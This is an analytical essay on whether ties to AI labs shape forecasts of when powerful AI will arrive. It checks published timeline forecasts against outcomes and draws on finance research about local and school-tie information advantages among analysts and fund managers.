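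The "late 2026" half of Anthropic's range has almost passed, and Amodei's own date seems to have moved later. In June 2026 he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling continued for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The middle of the company's range was about 21 months away in March 2025, and the middle of his new range was still about 18 months away in June 2026.

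If the prediction fails, that would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgment, because Anthropic had in effect given failure a 50% chance. Someone who had trusted Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% equally should then favour Greenblatt by 0.94 to 0.5, or about 65%. If the prediction comes true, the same person should favour Anthropic by 0.5 to 0.06, or 89%.

Greenblatt himself is fairly close to the labs. Redwood shares a building with METR and the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra were among those who discussed his article with him. He still thought Anthropic's date very unlikely, so being in this social circle does not simply mean adopting the labs' dates.

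### *AI 2027* against events

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario allowed 21 months between its publication in April 2025 and the start of 2027, when AI research was to begin speeding up dramatically. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, and the start of the speedup moves to December 2027. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which pushed its estimate to mid-2028.

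The result varied a great deal by subject:

- **Programming benchmark:** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- **Time horizons:** Progress matched the group's model almost exactly, but ran at only 66% of the pace on the graph it had published, because the graph contained an error.
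- **Help with AI research:** This was behind, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

The last item matters most here because people who hear about AI coding from excited lab engineers might well overestimate how much it helps. An ordinary modelling mistake could also have caused the overestimate, and the grading doesn't show which explanation is right.

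The headline figure also depends on the averaging method. The group averaged across categories because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The group later put the pace at closer to 75%, and in April 2026 the AI Futures Project said that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Within a year, its forecasters had concluded that they first overestimated progress and then underestimated it.

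A pace of 65% exaggerates how wrong the authors were. Kokotajlo's median when *AI 2027* came out was 2028, so he already thought events would more likely than not run behind the story. But the authors also graded their own predictions. They published a spreadsheet of them, which lets others check the numbers, but they had to judge for themselves whether vaguer passages had come true, and they found most of those on pace.

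Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander credits it with getting most of the next few years right, though he notes that a predicted wave of AI propaganda never came and that AI mastered the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than Kokotajlo expected. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published the forecast, so his best-known success can't have come from working there.

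Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote his essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, after leaving OpenAI. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away. It concerned competition between companies, and having worked at one of them evidently didn't help him get it right.

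### FutureSearch's longer forecast

The forecasting company FutureSearch worked on *AI 2027* but disagreed with its dates. It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters predicted. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) gave several reasons in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*. Real experiments can take weeks or months, however fast the AI planning them is. Labs might prefer to sell products rather than spend their computing power on their own research. A slower path would also give governments more time to step in.

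FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) claimed slight support for this view. By October 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2029, and only one of five labs, Anthropic, seemed to be focusing on speeding up its own research. FutureSearch also acknowledged that if AI did transform the world in 2029 or 2032, the AI Futures forecasters would still have been closer than FutureSearch.

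FutureSearch's argument about commerce has held up less well. According to Observer, AI shopping agents disappointed while coding agents boomed. A lab that sells coding agents is improving the tool its own researchers use, so it doesn't have to choose between customers and research as sharply as FutureSearch supposed. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed also counts against the argument. FutureSearch's argument about slow experiments and its forecast date are both still unresolved.

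Sorting forecasters by organisation would have put Dan Schwarz, who wrote the October review, in the wrong group. He said his own view was closer to those heard at a San Francisco AI house party than to his company's median. He borrowed the phrase from Karpathy, who had called his own timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than those at such parties.

### The expert panel's low forecasts

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel mostly work outside the frontier labs. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reportedly scored 33% soon afterwards, matching the median forecast for the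 end of 2030.

One reader pointed out, however, that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the rise from 7% to 33% is weaker evidence of a leap than it seems, because it was a rise from one problem to five.

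Other results make bad luck an unlikely explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. It also reported that in spring 2026 the panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Mythos, published on 8 May, was already in that range.

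### Which way the errors ran

The record partly fits a pattern in which distant forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and people near the labs set their dates too early. The panel's benchmark forecasts were repeatedly too low. Amodei missed his first deadline for code, Anthropic's date for powerful AI is slipping, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred.

But the AI Digest respondents, who gave early dates, also forecast too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and Cotra forecast too low on time horizons. The type of forecast seems to have mattered at least as much as the forecaster's views on timelines. Forecasts of a specific score or dollar amount for the next year were more often too low than too high, while forecasts that AI could take over a whole kind of work by a given date were too early or look likely to be.

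The second half of that pattern is partly due to timing. We can check a forecast of powerful AI for 2026 by 2026, but a forecast for 2050 can be proven wrong before then only if the AI arrives sooner. So even if forecasters who chose early dates and those who chose late ones were equally inaccurate, almost all the failures visible so far would come from the first group.

There is less evidence on whether private information improves forecasts. Early knowledge of o3 would have helped for a few weeks, and several people with ties to labs finished near the top of the AI Digest table. But lab leaders, who have the most private information, gave dates that were too early. They may have misjudged what their information meant, or named early dates for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

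### Why a good year on benchmarks says little about AGI

Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the benchmarks as well as those who expected it earlier. AI Futures Project noted that the respondents had been about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for the milestone, which would "naively" suggest that the world was on track for 2030. The same reasoning would put the world on track for the later dates too.

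Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch's example is Lifland and Erdil, who differ mainly over how much a high score means. Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI early predicts a benchmark score of 45%, and one who expects it late predicts 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A result of 40.7% would favour the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. A reader who had thought them equally credible should then give the second forecaster's view a probability of 52% and the first's 48%.

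Models that improve on one benchmark tend to improve on the others, so five good benchmark forecasts in a single year are closer to one independent success than to five.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. RE-Bench gives an AI a clean problem and quick feedback, as Epoch AI points out, while research inside a lab involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Naam calculates that time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the tasks AI can handle reliably inside OpenAI. Closing that gap takes about five doublings, or 20 months if the length of real tasks AI can handle doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every eight. Two people could therefore predict every benchmark score for 2026 correctly and still disagree by 20 months about when AI will do the work.

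## Case histories of changed dates and early information

A few forecasters have published their dates for years, usually with reasons, so we can check whether the dates changed after a new job, a conversation or a model release. This gives us evidence about why they chose their dates, which we can't get from benchmark scores. But these forecasters are well known partly because their forecasts were striking, so they are a poor sample of everyone with ties to a lab.

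### Ajeya Cotra's late date

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2052 for transformative AI despite her close ties to OpenAI. She was forecasting an extreme event, and told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that AI would count as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra's date depended on how much computing power such a system would need, how much labs would spend, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she came close on spending and prices but was far too cautious about algorithms. She assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was 200%. Over five years, training becomes 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient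 at 200%. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

Friends at a lab should have been most useful for estimating algorithmic progress. Anyone can look up chip prices, but labs develop new training methods and don't have to publish them. Either the people around Cotra didn't know how fast algorithms were improving, or what they knew never reached her model. Her ties to OpenAI didn't prevent a large mistake that made her forecast date too late.

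Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She cited surprisingly fast progress in AI and thought labs might be able to train transformative systems on short tasks, which takes less computing power than training on long ones. She also set a lower bar for what would be transformative, so part of the change may reflect an easier target rather than faster progress. Alexander reports that she was partly persuaded by her colleague Tom Davidson's newer model. None of these reasons required inside knowledge of a lab, and she also listed reasons to expect delay, including regulation and the huge investments labs would need.

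A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have shaped Cotra's dates. Her update shortened her timeline through about five separate changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. With so many assumptions to adjust, a modeller could drift, without noticing, towards dates that her colleagues find respectable. The commenter admitted that they couldn't show this had happened.

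Social pressure on Cotra's forecasts is hard to demonstrate. In 2020, it could have kept her date as late as 2052, because many researchers would have found 2030 eccentric. By 2022, it could have pulled her date earlier, to 2040, because people around her were starting to expect AGI sooner. If social pressure explains both dates equally well, neither is evidence for it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo before, during and after OpenAI

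Kokotajlo's forecast dates moved much further than Cotra's, mostly before he worked at a lab. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tracks his median forecast for AGI from 2018 onward and Lifland's from 2021.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
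| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| First seven months of 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No record |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

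The oldest entries are rough. Lifland and colleagues inferred the 2070 date from the 30% chance that Kokotajlo gave to human-level AI by 2040, and his 2030 date was for a "point of no return", which might not coincide with AGI. Even so, his median moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022, and 41 years of that shift came before he joined OpenAI. The fastest change, from about 2050 to about 2030, took less than a year and came in 2020, the year OpenAI published GPT-3.

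Kokotajlo also wrote his best-known early forecast, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), before he had the job, while he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, treated it as fact while writing 2023, and continued this way through 2026. He told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that he had asked what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. A model that predicts text could become a chatbot, a chatbot could write notes to itself before answering, and several such systems could check one another's work. He thought he had been lucky to get the years right. He did less well on hardware, since he expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024.

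Kokotajlo mostly borrowed Cotra's forecasts of how training costs would fall, though he expected them to fall about 50% faster than she did in the near term. His median was 2029, while hers was still around 2050. They were forecasting slightly different events, but inside information is unlikely to explain a gap of about twenty years. Both relied on the same public trends, and Cotra, who gave the later date, had closer ties to OpenAI.

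The final part of the change in Kokotajlo's median, from 2029 to 2027, came around the time he joined OpenAI. Lifland and colleagues are inconsistent about the timing. They quote him as saying he joined in early 2022 with a median of 2029, but also write that he joined late that year and that his median then dropped. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so his median could have dropped that winter even if he hadn't taken the job. In a review of his essay that December, he wrote that the bulk of his change since 2021 came from public information, not from what he had seen inside OpenAI. Taken literally, that means private information accounts for less than one of the two years.

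We can't know what Kokotajlo would have believed if he had stayed outside the labs, but Lifland, who had no lab job, offers a rough comparison. When Kokotajlo revised his median at the end of 2022, his expected wait for AGI fell from about 6.5 years to 4.5, or by about 30%. Lifland's median moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024. Measured from January 2024, his expected wait fell from 26.5 years to 14.5, or by 45%. Lifland is only one person, but his forecasts show that someone outside the labs could shorten his timeline by at least as much over a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

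Kokotajlo's median then stayed at 2027 until early 2025, by which time he had left OpenAI. If enthusiastic colleagues had been gradually persuading him, his date should have kept moving earlier. He also disagreed with OpenAI's leadership while he worked there. Altman had predicted a "very slow takeoff", meaning a gradual transition to much more powerful AI, but Kokotajlo expected a faster one and wrote in a public forum that many people at OpenAI were mistaken. When a reader asked how his timelines compared with the average employee's, he answered that he didn't know enough to say and would want approval before speaking for others.

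*SE Gyges' response to AI-2027* objects that Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI shows only that he disagreed with the company in at least one serious way, and that he may still take most of his assumptions from it. He already expected AGI around 2029 when he was an outsider, which partly answers this objection. But outsiders also form their views from what labs publish, and his 2021 essay started from GPT-3.

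Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and a few people Kokotajlo knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had been too optimistic about AGI arriving by early 2026. He forecast later dates than they did in those years, so he hadn't adopted the most extreme view around him. He also mentioned Shane Legg, who in the 2000s expected AGI in the late 2020s and co-founded DeepMind for that reason. Legg held this belief before DeepMind existed, so it can't have come from working there.

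### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Lifland is unusually frank about social influence on his forecasts. In 2021 he accepted roughly Karnofsky's dates, with a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and assumed that people who expected AI early were more likely to go into AI safety. He moved the 2060 date to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark. In mid-2024 his median went from 2038 to 2035. He had forgotten why, but thought it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

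By his own recollection, the people around him therefore account for at most three years of that revision. He didn't say who they were or whether any worked at a lab, and they may have given him good arguments. He could also have been influenced at other times without noticing. In January 2024, when work began on *AI 2027*, his median was 11 years later than Kokotajlo's, but by April 2025 the gap was three years. The gap would be expected to narrow whether the two were examining the same evidence together or influencing each other.

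From 2025 onwards, the group's members gave reasons for most of their revisions. Some of those reasons were based on public information, and others on conversations or unpublished work.

| Revision | Public evidence | Conversations and unpublished work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Kokotajlo later | Signs that pretraining, the first stage of training a model, was yielding smaller gains | An argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were still developing |
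| July to August 2025: both later | METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down (Lifland) | Corrections to the group's own model (Lifland); a conversation with Greenblatt (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026: both earlier | METR's revised time horizons, results for three new models, and Claude Code's revenue of over $2.5 billion a year | Claims by lab researchers, some made in private |
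| August 2026: slightly earlier | Company revenue, surveys of Anthropic's staff, and events compared with *AI 2027* | Greenblatt's estimate of AI's help with research, colleagues' opinions, and a forthcoming test of AI's judgment about research |

Private conversations sometimes lengthened Kokotajlo's timelines. In February 2025 he moved his forecast later, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's argument convinced him. He moved it later again that August, the day after talking to Greenblatt. A year later, Lifland and Greenblatt helped persuade him to assume slower growth than Anthropic's staff surveys implied. Lifland, Jurkovic and Greenblatt all worked outside the labs. These changes are the opposite of what we'd expect if Kokotajlo simply absorbed optimism from his friends.

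Public data are enough to explain the April 2026 revision. AI Futures Project had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo lowered this to four. He also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one. Suppose the best model could then do one-hour tasks, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years would take about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one year would take 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. By this simple calculation, the date moves 25 months closer. Kokotajlo moved his median by less, about 18 months.

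The new doubling time came from published measurements, but Kokotajlo lowered the requirement on his own judgment because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the same calculation, with the old doubling time, that change alone moves the date about nine months earlier. Anyone could use Opus 4.6, but people surrounded by excited programmers might be more easily impressed by it.

The group gave little weight to what lab researchers told them. Some researchers its members respected said repeatedly, in public and in private, that they expected labs to automate AI research even sooner than the group did. The group reasoned that if nobody at the labs had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt the forecast, so the fact that some people there did expect it must count slightly in its favour.

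This reasoning is sound, but finding believers should change a forecast very little. Labs employ thousands of people, so a few of them will probably expect fast progress whether or not it is coming. Suppose the chance of finding some respected believers is 99% if the automated coder will arrive by 2029 and 90% if it won't. Someone who starts with a 50% probability of arrival by 2029 should then move to 52% after finding believers, or to 9% after finding none.

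In August, Kokotajlo became more confident for another reason. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that he had extrapolated from time horizons, AI's help with coding and company revenue, and was struck that all three methods gave about the same date for the automated coder. He considered the results independent, but he had chosen the inputs for each method himself. The group admits that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three unconnected forecasters had each used one method.

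### Andrej Karpathy and coding agents

Karpathy had spent longer around OpenAI than Kokotajlo, but in October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party. But two months later, Business Today's *Never felt this behind* (2025) quoted a post in which he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and could be ten times more powerful if he learned to use the new tools properly. In a February post reproduced by Willison (2026), he added that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

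Karpathy formed this opinion by using products that anyone could buy. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he thought Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex had crossed a threshold in how coherently they worked. He could take on projects that hadn't been worth the effort before, and he noticed his ability to write code by hand was fading.

Friends at the labs may have told him what was coming, but he didn't need their help to notice the change. Willison observed a similar pattern in the public coding record of Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, whose contributions were sparse through the second half of 2025 and then increased significantly from December.

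Kokotajlo's group and Karpathy started from very different dates, but both became more impressed by AI coding over the same winter. The most likely common cause is better public models. Wiblin (2026) found the same shift among AI experts more broadly. He had recorded a video about why so many of them had moved their dates later, but opinion began to reverse before he could publish it. Some of these experts may have been copying one another. Wiblin thought the evidence for acceleration was less decisive than it looked, because models still struggled with complex real-world work.

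Karpathy's reversal was about coding agents. Someone can find them astonishing and still expect AGI in the mid-2030s, so we can't tell from his posts whether, or how far, his date for AGI moved. His change of mind also made the news because it was dramatic. A former lab employee who tried the same tools in December and remained unimpressed would have attracted less attention, so a collection of published reversals will make them seem more common than they are.

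### GPT-5 and the excitement before its release

In July 2025, Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he hadn't understood, and that he had felt useless compared with it. A listener could easily have concluded that AGI was closer than expected. When OpenAI released the model in August, many users were disappointed.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks. If OpenAI had expected large gains from more pretraining, it would probably have done more. Greenblatt therefore took GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI expected much larger gains from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining.

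He also calculated that if time horizons kept doubling every 170 days, AI would need another four years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Four years is about 8.6 doublings at that rate, which implies that when he made the calculation, AI could do tasks of about 26 minutes. He thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once it could do month-long tasks.

Well before August, OpenAI's researchers would have known how the company had trained GPT-5. A friend who learned this would have had reason to move their forecast date later, but one who heard only the excitement might have moved it earlier. Some news of weaker pretraining had already reached outsiders by February, when Kokotajlo mentioned it in explaining his move to 2028.

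Greenblatt's later revision suggests caution about reading too much into one release, since a forecaster who treated GPT-5 as proof of a lasting slowdown would have been wrong within a year. He had expected AI progress in 2026 to be somewhat slower than in 2025. By the time of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he expected it to be faster. He had learned that AI could complete very large programming tasks when the results were easy to check, and he thought that more useful AI would also accelerate AI research.

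### Mythos, and bets on OpenAI's products

METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published its estimate in May, so its evaluators knew the result up to two months before the public. The model was well ahead of schedule, and Lifland and colleagues' August update allows a rough estimate of how far. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up from AI coding tools rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Subtracting 1 from each figure gives a twelvefold increase, or about 3.6 doublings, one every two months. Lifland and colleagues corrected the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend. At that rate, 3.6 doublings would have taken 12.5 months instead of seven, so they were in effect treating Mythos as five and a half months early.

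An evaluator who learned this in March could reasonably have moved their forecast date about six months earlier if the advance was a single jump, or further if it signalled a lasting change in the rate of progress. There is no sign that METR's neighbours heard about it. The AI Futures Project, which works in the same office block, published its revision on 2 April and listed three newly evaluated models among its reasons, but not Mythos. The omission is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, since anyone who heard the result in confidence couldn't have cited it.

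Trading can reveal private knowledge. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people bet on future events. In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with these markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't reveal the person's name or what they had bet on.

Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that thirteen new Polymarket accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT browser in the 40 hours before it happened. The same analysis flagged 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. Nobody has shown that OpenAI staff controlled those accounts, and rumours or lucky guesses could have led to the same bets.

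Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted insiders and claimed that insiders' bets provide a useful signal. If insiders made the browser bets, those bets gave the public less than two days' notice of a product launch. Insiders knew o3's score a few weeks early, and METR had about two months with Mythos. These periods were all short compared with the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates.

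An employee can know a launch date for certain, but nobody at a lab can know the date of AGI with the same certainty. A lack of insider bets on AGI would also be weak evidence of what lab staff believe, because someone confident that AGI would arrive in 2028 would have to tie up money in the bet until then, and could probably profit more by holding shares in the lab.

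## Stock analysts and fund managers: where the effect of closeness has been measured

The bets on OpenAI's browser launch are hard to interpret because nobody outside Polymarket knows who placed them. In the stock market, researchers can often find out where an investor works, where an analyst went to university, and what each bought or recommended. They also learn within months who was right. Economists have therefore measured how ties to a company affect people's judgment of it.

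Most of their studies concern two professions. Fund managers invest other people's money. Analysts, many of whom work for brokers, forecast companies' earnings and recommend buying or selling their shares. Researchers usually judge an investment or recommendation by its abnormal return, which is its return minus that of similar stocks over the same period. Share prices already reflect most public information, so someone who keeps earning abnormal returns probably knows or understands something that other investors don't.

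### Working near the company

Coval and Moskowitz (2001) found in *The Geography of Investment* that mutual fund managers earned substantial abnormal returns on companies near their offices. According to Chicago Booth's *A Local Information Advantage*, they used funds' quarterly holdings from 1975 to 1994 and counted a company as local if it was within about 60 miles. The average manager's local stocks earned 2.67% a year more than the distant ones. The local stocks that managers avoided returned about 3% a year less than the local stocks they held, so a booming local economy can't fully explain the advantage.

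The gains were largest for small, old funds in remote places, while large, young funds in crowded financial centres had no such advantage. Moskowitz called this a "country club effect", since fund managers in a small community may socialise with the chief executives of local companies. But a nearby manager can also visit a factory or talk to suppliers more easily, so the result is consistent with closer attention as well as private tips.

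*The Geography of Equity Analysis* (Malloy, 2005) found a similar pattern among analysts. Those who worked near a company forecast its earnings more accurately, and share prices moved more when they revised their forecasts. Again, the effect was strongest for companies in small cities and remote areas.

The evidence on amateur investors conflicts. *Local Does as Local Is* reports that between 1991 and 1996 American households earned 3.7% a year more on local stocks than on others. Mark Seasholes and Ning Zhu studied 43,132 households over the same years and found no real advantage, according to HKUST's *Individual investors and local bias* (2011). Local holdings beat the market by only 0.8% a year, and the local stocks that households bought did significantly worse than the ones they sold. The 3.7% is measured against non-local stocks and the 0.8% against the market, which may explain part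 of the gap. If Seasholes and Zhu are right, people can favour companies they live near without knowing anything useful about them.

### School ties and Regulation FD

Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, compared the universities that analysts had attended with those of senior executives at the companies they covered. Analysts' recommendations earned up to 6.60% a year more when the analyst and an executive had attended the same university.

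This doesn't prove that executives were passing secrets to fellow alumni. An analyst might be better at predicting the decisions of someone with similar training, or might study a company more closely because a fellow alumnus runs it. A change in American law let researchers separate these explanations.

Until Regulation Fair Disclosure (Reg FD) took effect on 23 October 2000, American companies could give important news to favoured analysts before anyone else. The rule required a company that deliberately revealed important information to reveal it to all investors at once, and a company that let it slip to publish it within 24 hours. *Thy Neighbor's Portfolio* (Hong, Kubik and Stein, 2005) cites a survey in which about 90% of analysts said they had interviewed top managers individually before the rule. Roughly 70% of those analysts reported less of this contact afterwards.

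Bernile, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Has Local Informational Advantage Disappeared?*, describe the kind of tip that regulators wanted to stop. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the chief executive of Siebel Systems, a technology company, had told an invitation-only conference that business was returning to normal. Three weeks earlier, he had made negative statements. Some attendees bought shares or told others who did, and the price rose by about 20% in a day.

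Before Reg FD, the buy recommendations of analysts with school ties earned an extra 9.36% a year, but afterwards the premium was nearly zero. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Sell Side School Ties*, which reproduces part of the study, gives a range of 8.16% to 9.36% for the earlier period. The lower figure has a t-statistic of 4.35, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 11.8%. The share of stocks with a school tie didn't change significantly, so the premium is unlikely to have fallen because different people became analysts.

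The ban on private tips took away only the analysts' legal opportunity to hear important news first. They still had their degrees, their friends and whatever understanding they had of fellow alumni. If six points of a nine-point premium had come from private tips and three from shared training, the ban should have left a premium of three points. Almost nothing was left, so private information seems to have produced nearly all of the premium.

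Something else might have changed around 2000, such as the spread of the internet. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran the same test in the United Kingdom, which also had the internet but didn't change its disclosure rules in those years. The British premium stayed large throughout, at 24% a year according to IR Impact's *How social networks affect analyst recommendations* (2010). This comparison can't rule out changes specific to the United States, where Congress tightened financial reporting in 2002 and a 2003 settlement separated research from investment banking at ten large brokers. But neither reform targeted private tips, so Reg FD remains the best explanation.

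### How long an advantage lasts

Reg FD ended some advantages of being close to a company, but not all of them. Bernile and colleagues found that large investors' local stocks beat their distant ones by about 1.5% a year in the late 1990s, but not after 2000. Nearby analysts also lost their extra accuracy. However, the investor results came from quarterly lists of holdings, which omit any stock that a fund buys and sells between lists.

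Bernile and colleagues examined individual trades from 1999 to 2010 and found that institutions still profited from local knowledge. By the end of the quarter, the local stocks that institutions bought had beaten the local stocks they sold by 0.21% to 0.34%, after trading costs and adjustments for the type of stock. They gained nothing on distant stocks. The local advantage had once shown up in quarterly holdings, but now it seemed to last only weeks, about as long as early news of o3's benchmark score would have helped an AI forecaster.

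Bernile and colleagues can't attribute the change to Reg FD alone, because the proportion of Americans who used the internet also rose from 36% to 62% between the end of 1999 and 2003, which made company news much easier to get from a distance. Local analysts also may not have lost their advantage for good. Liu, Yang and Ward studied earnings forecasts from January 2016 to June 2020 and found that, outside Covid-19 lockdowns, local analysts were more accurate on average. The advantage may have returned, or Bernile and colleagues may have missed a small one that remained.

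### Managers who copy their neighbours

Fund managers also have ties to one another. Hong and colleagues tested whether managers in the same city bought the same stocks, using a sample that reached 1,635 funds by the end of 1998. If the other fund companies in Boston moved an extra 1% of their portfolios into Intel, a Boston manager would move about 0.13 percentage points more into Intel than a manager in another city would. The pattern appeared in all 15 cities they examined. Unusually strong local enthusiasm for a stock affected a manager's holding about four times as much as being near the company did.

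Hong and colleagues checked whether the managers might all have been hearing from the same executives by removing every stock based in the fund's own region, and the effect barely changed. It also persisted after Reg FD, at about 0.08 in each of the next two quarters compared with an average of 0.12 before. That fall wasn't statistically significant, though it leaves room for private tips to have played some part. Reg FD eliminated the school-tie premium but left most of the copying in place, which suggests that managers were mainly influencing one another.

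Managers could also have been reading the same local newspaper, or copying their peers because being wrong is less risky for a career when others are wrong too. Career worries can't be the whole explanation, because a separate study found the same pattern among individual investors. Hong and colleagues added that they couldn't tell whether managers were spreading sound information or unfounded excitement, because they had looked at trades but not at profits.

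Pool, Stoffman and Yonker did look at profits in *The People in Your Neighborhood*. They found that fund managers who lived in the same neighbourhood held much more similar portfolios than managers who lived in different neighbourhoods of the same city. Buying the stocks that neighbouring managers bought, and betting against those they sold, would have earned a positive return after adjusting for risk. So on average, neighbours were passing on valuable information, even if some of their shared ideas were bad.

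Analysts also benefit from one another. *Equity analyst social interactions and geographic information transmission* (Chen, Mayew and Yan, 2022) found that analysts forecast more accurately when colleagues in their office covered other companies in the same area. This helped most when the analysts had little access to a company's managers. Bartram, Chhaochharia and colleagues (2024) found that distant analysts became more accurate by learning from local ones, and that the average forecast improved too. Deference can therefore make a whole group more accurate if its members defer to people who know more.

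It works less well if everyone has the same sources. *Do Analysts Learn from Each Other?* finds that when the analysts covering a company are more geographically spread out, their forecasts are less correlated and each analyst is more accurate. By the earlier formula for correlated forecasts, ten equally good forecasts are worth about 1.6 independent ones if their errors correlate at 0.6, and 2.7 at 0.3. Yet *The Value of Differing Points of View* reports that over half of American research analysts work on or near Wall Street.

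### Favouritism

A bank that helps a company sell shares to the public has a commercial reason to want its own analysts to praise that company. Michaely and Womack studied such analysts in 1999, and in 2005 Malloy described their bias as well documented, but he found it mostly among analysts who worked far from the company. Perhaps nearby analysts knew enough about the company to resist pressure from their employer. Financial ties and physical closeness had different effects, so it would be a mistake to treat both as "closeness".

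People can also show favouritism without any financial tie. Marginal Revolution's *Cultural biases in equity analysis* (2020) summarises a paper by Vesa Pursiainen on whether analysts rate companies more favourably when they come from countries that the analysts' compatriots tend to trust. He estimated that a Norwegian analyst was 8.4 percentage points more likely than an Austrian to recommend buying a Danish company. He compared ratings of the same company in the same month, so the company's quality can't explain the difference, and he allowed for how generous each analyst was in general.

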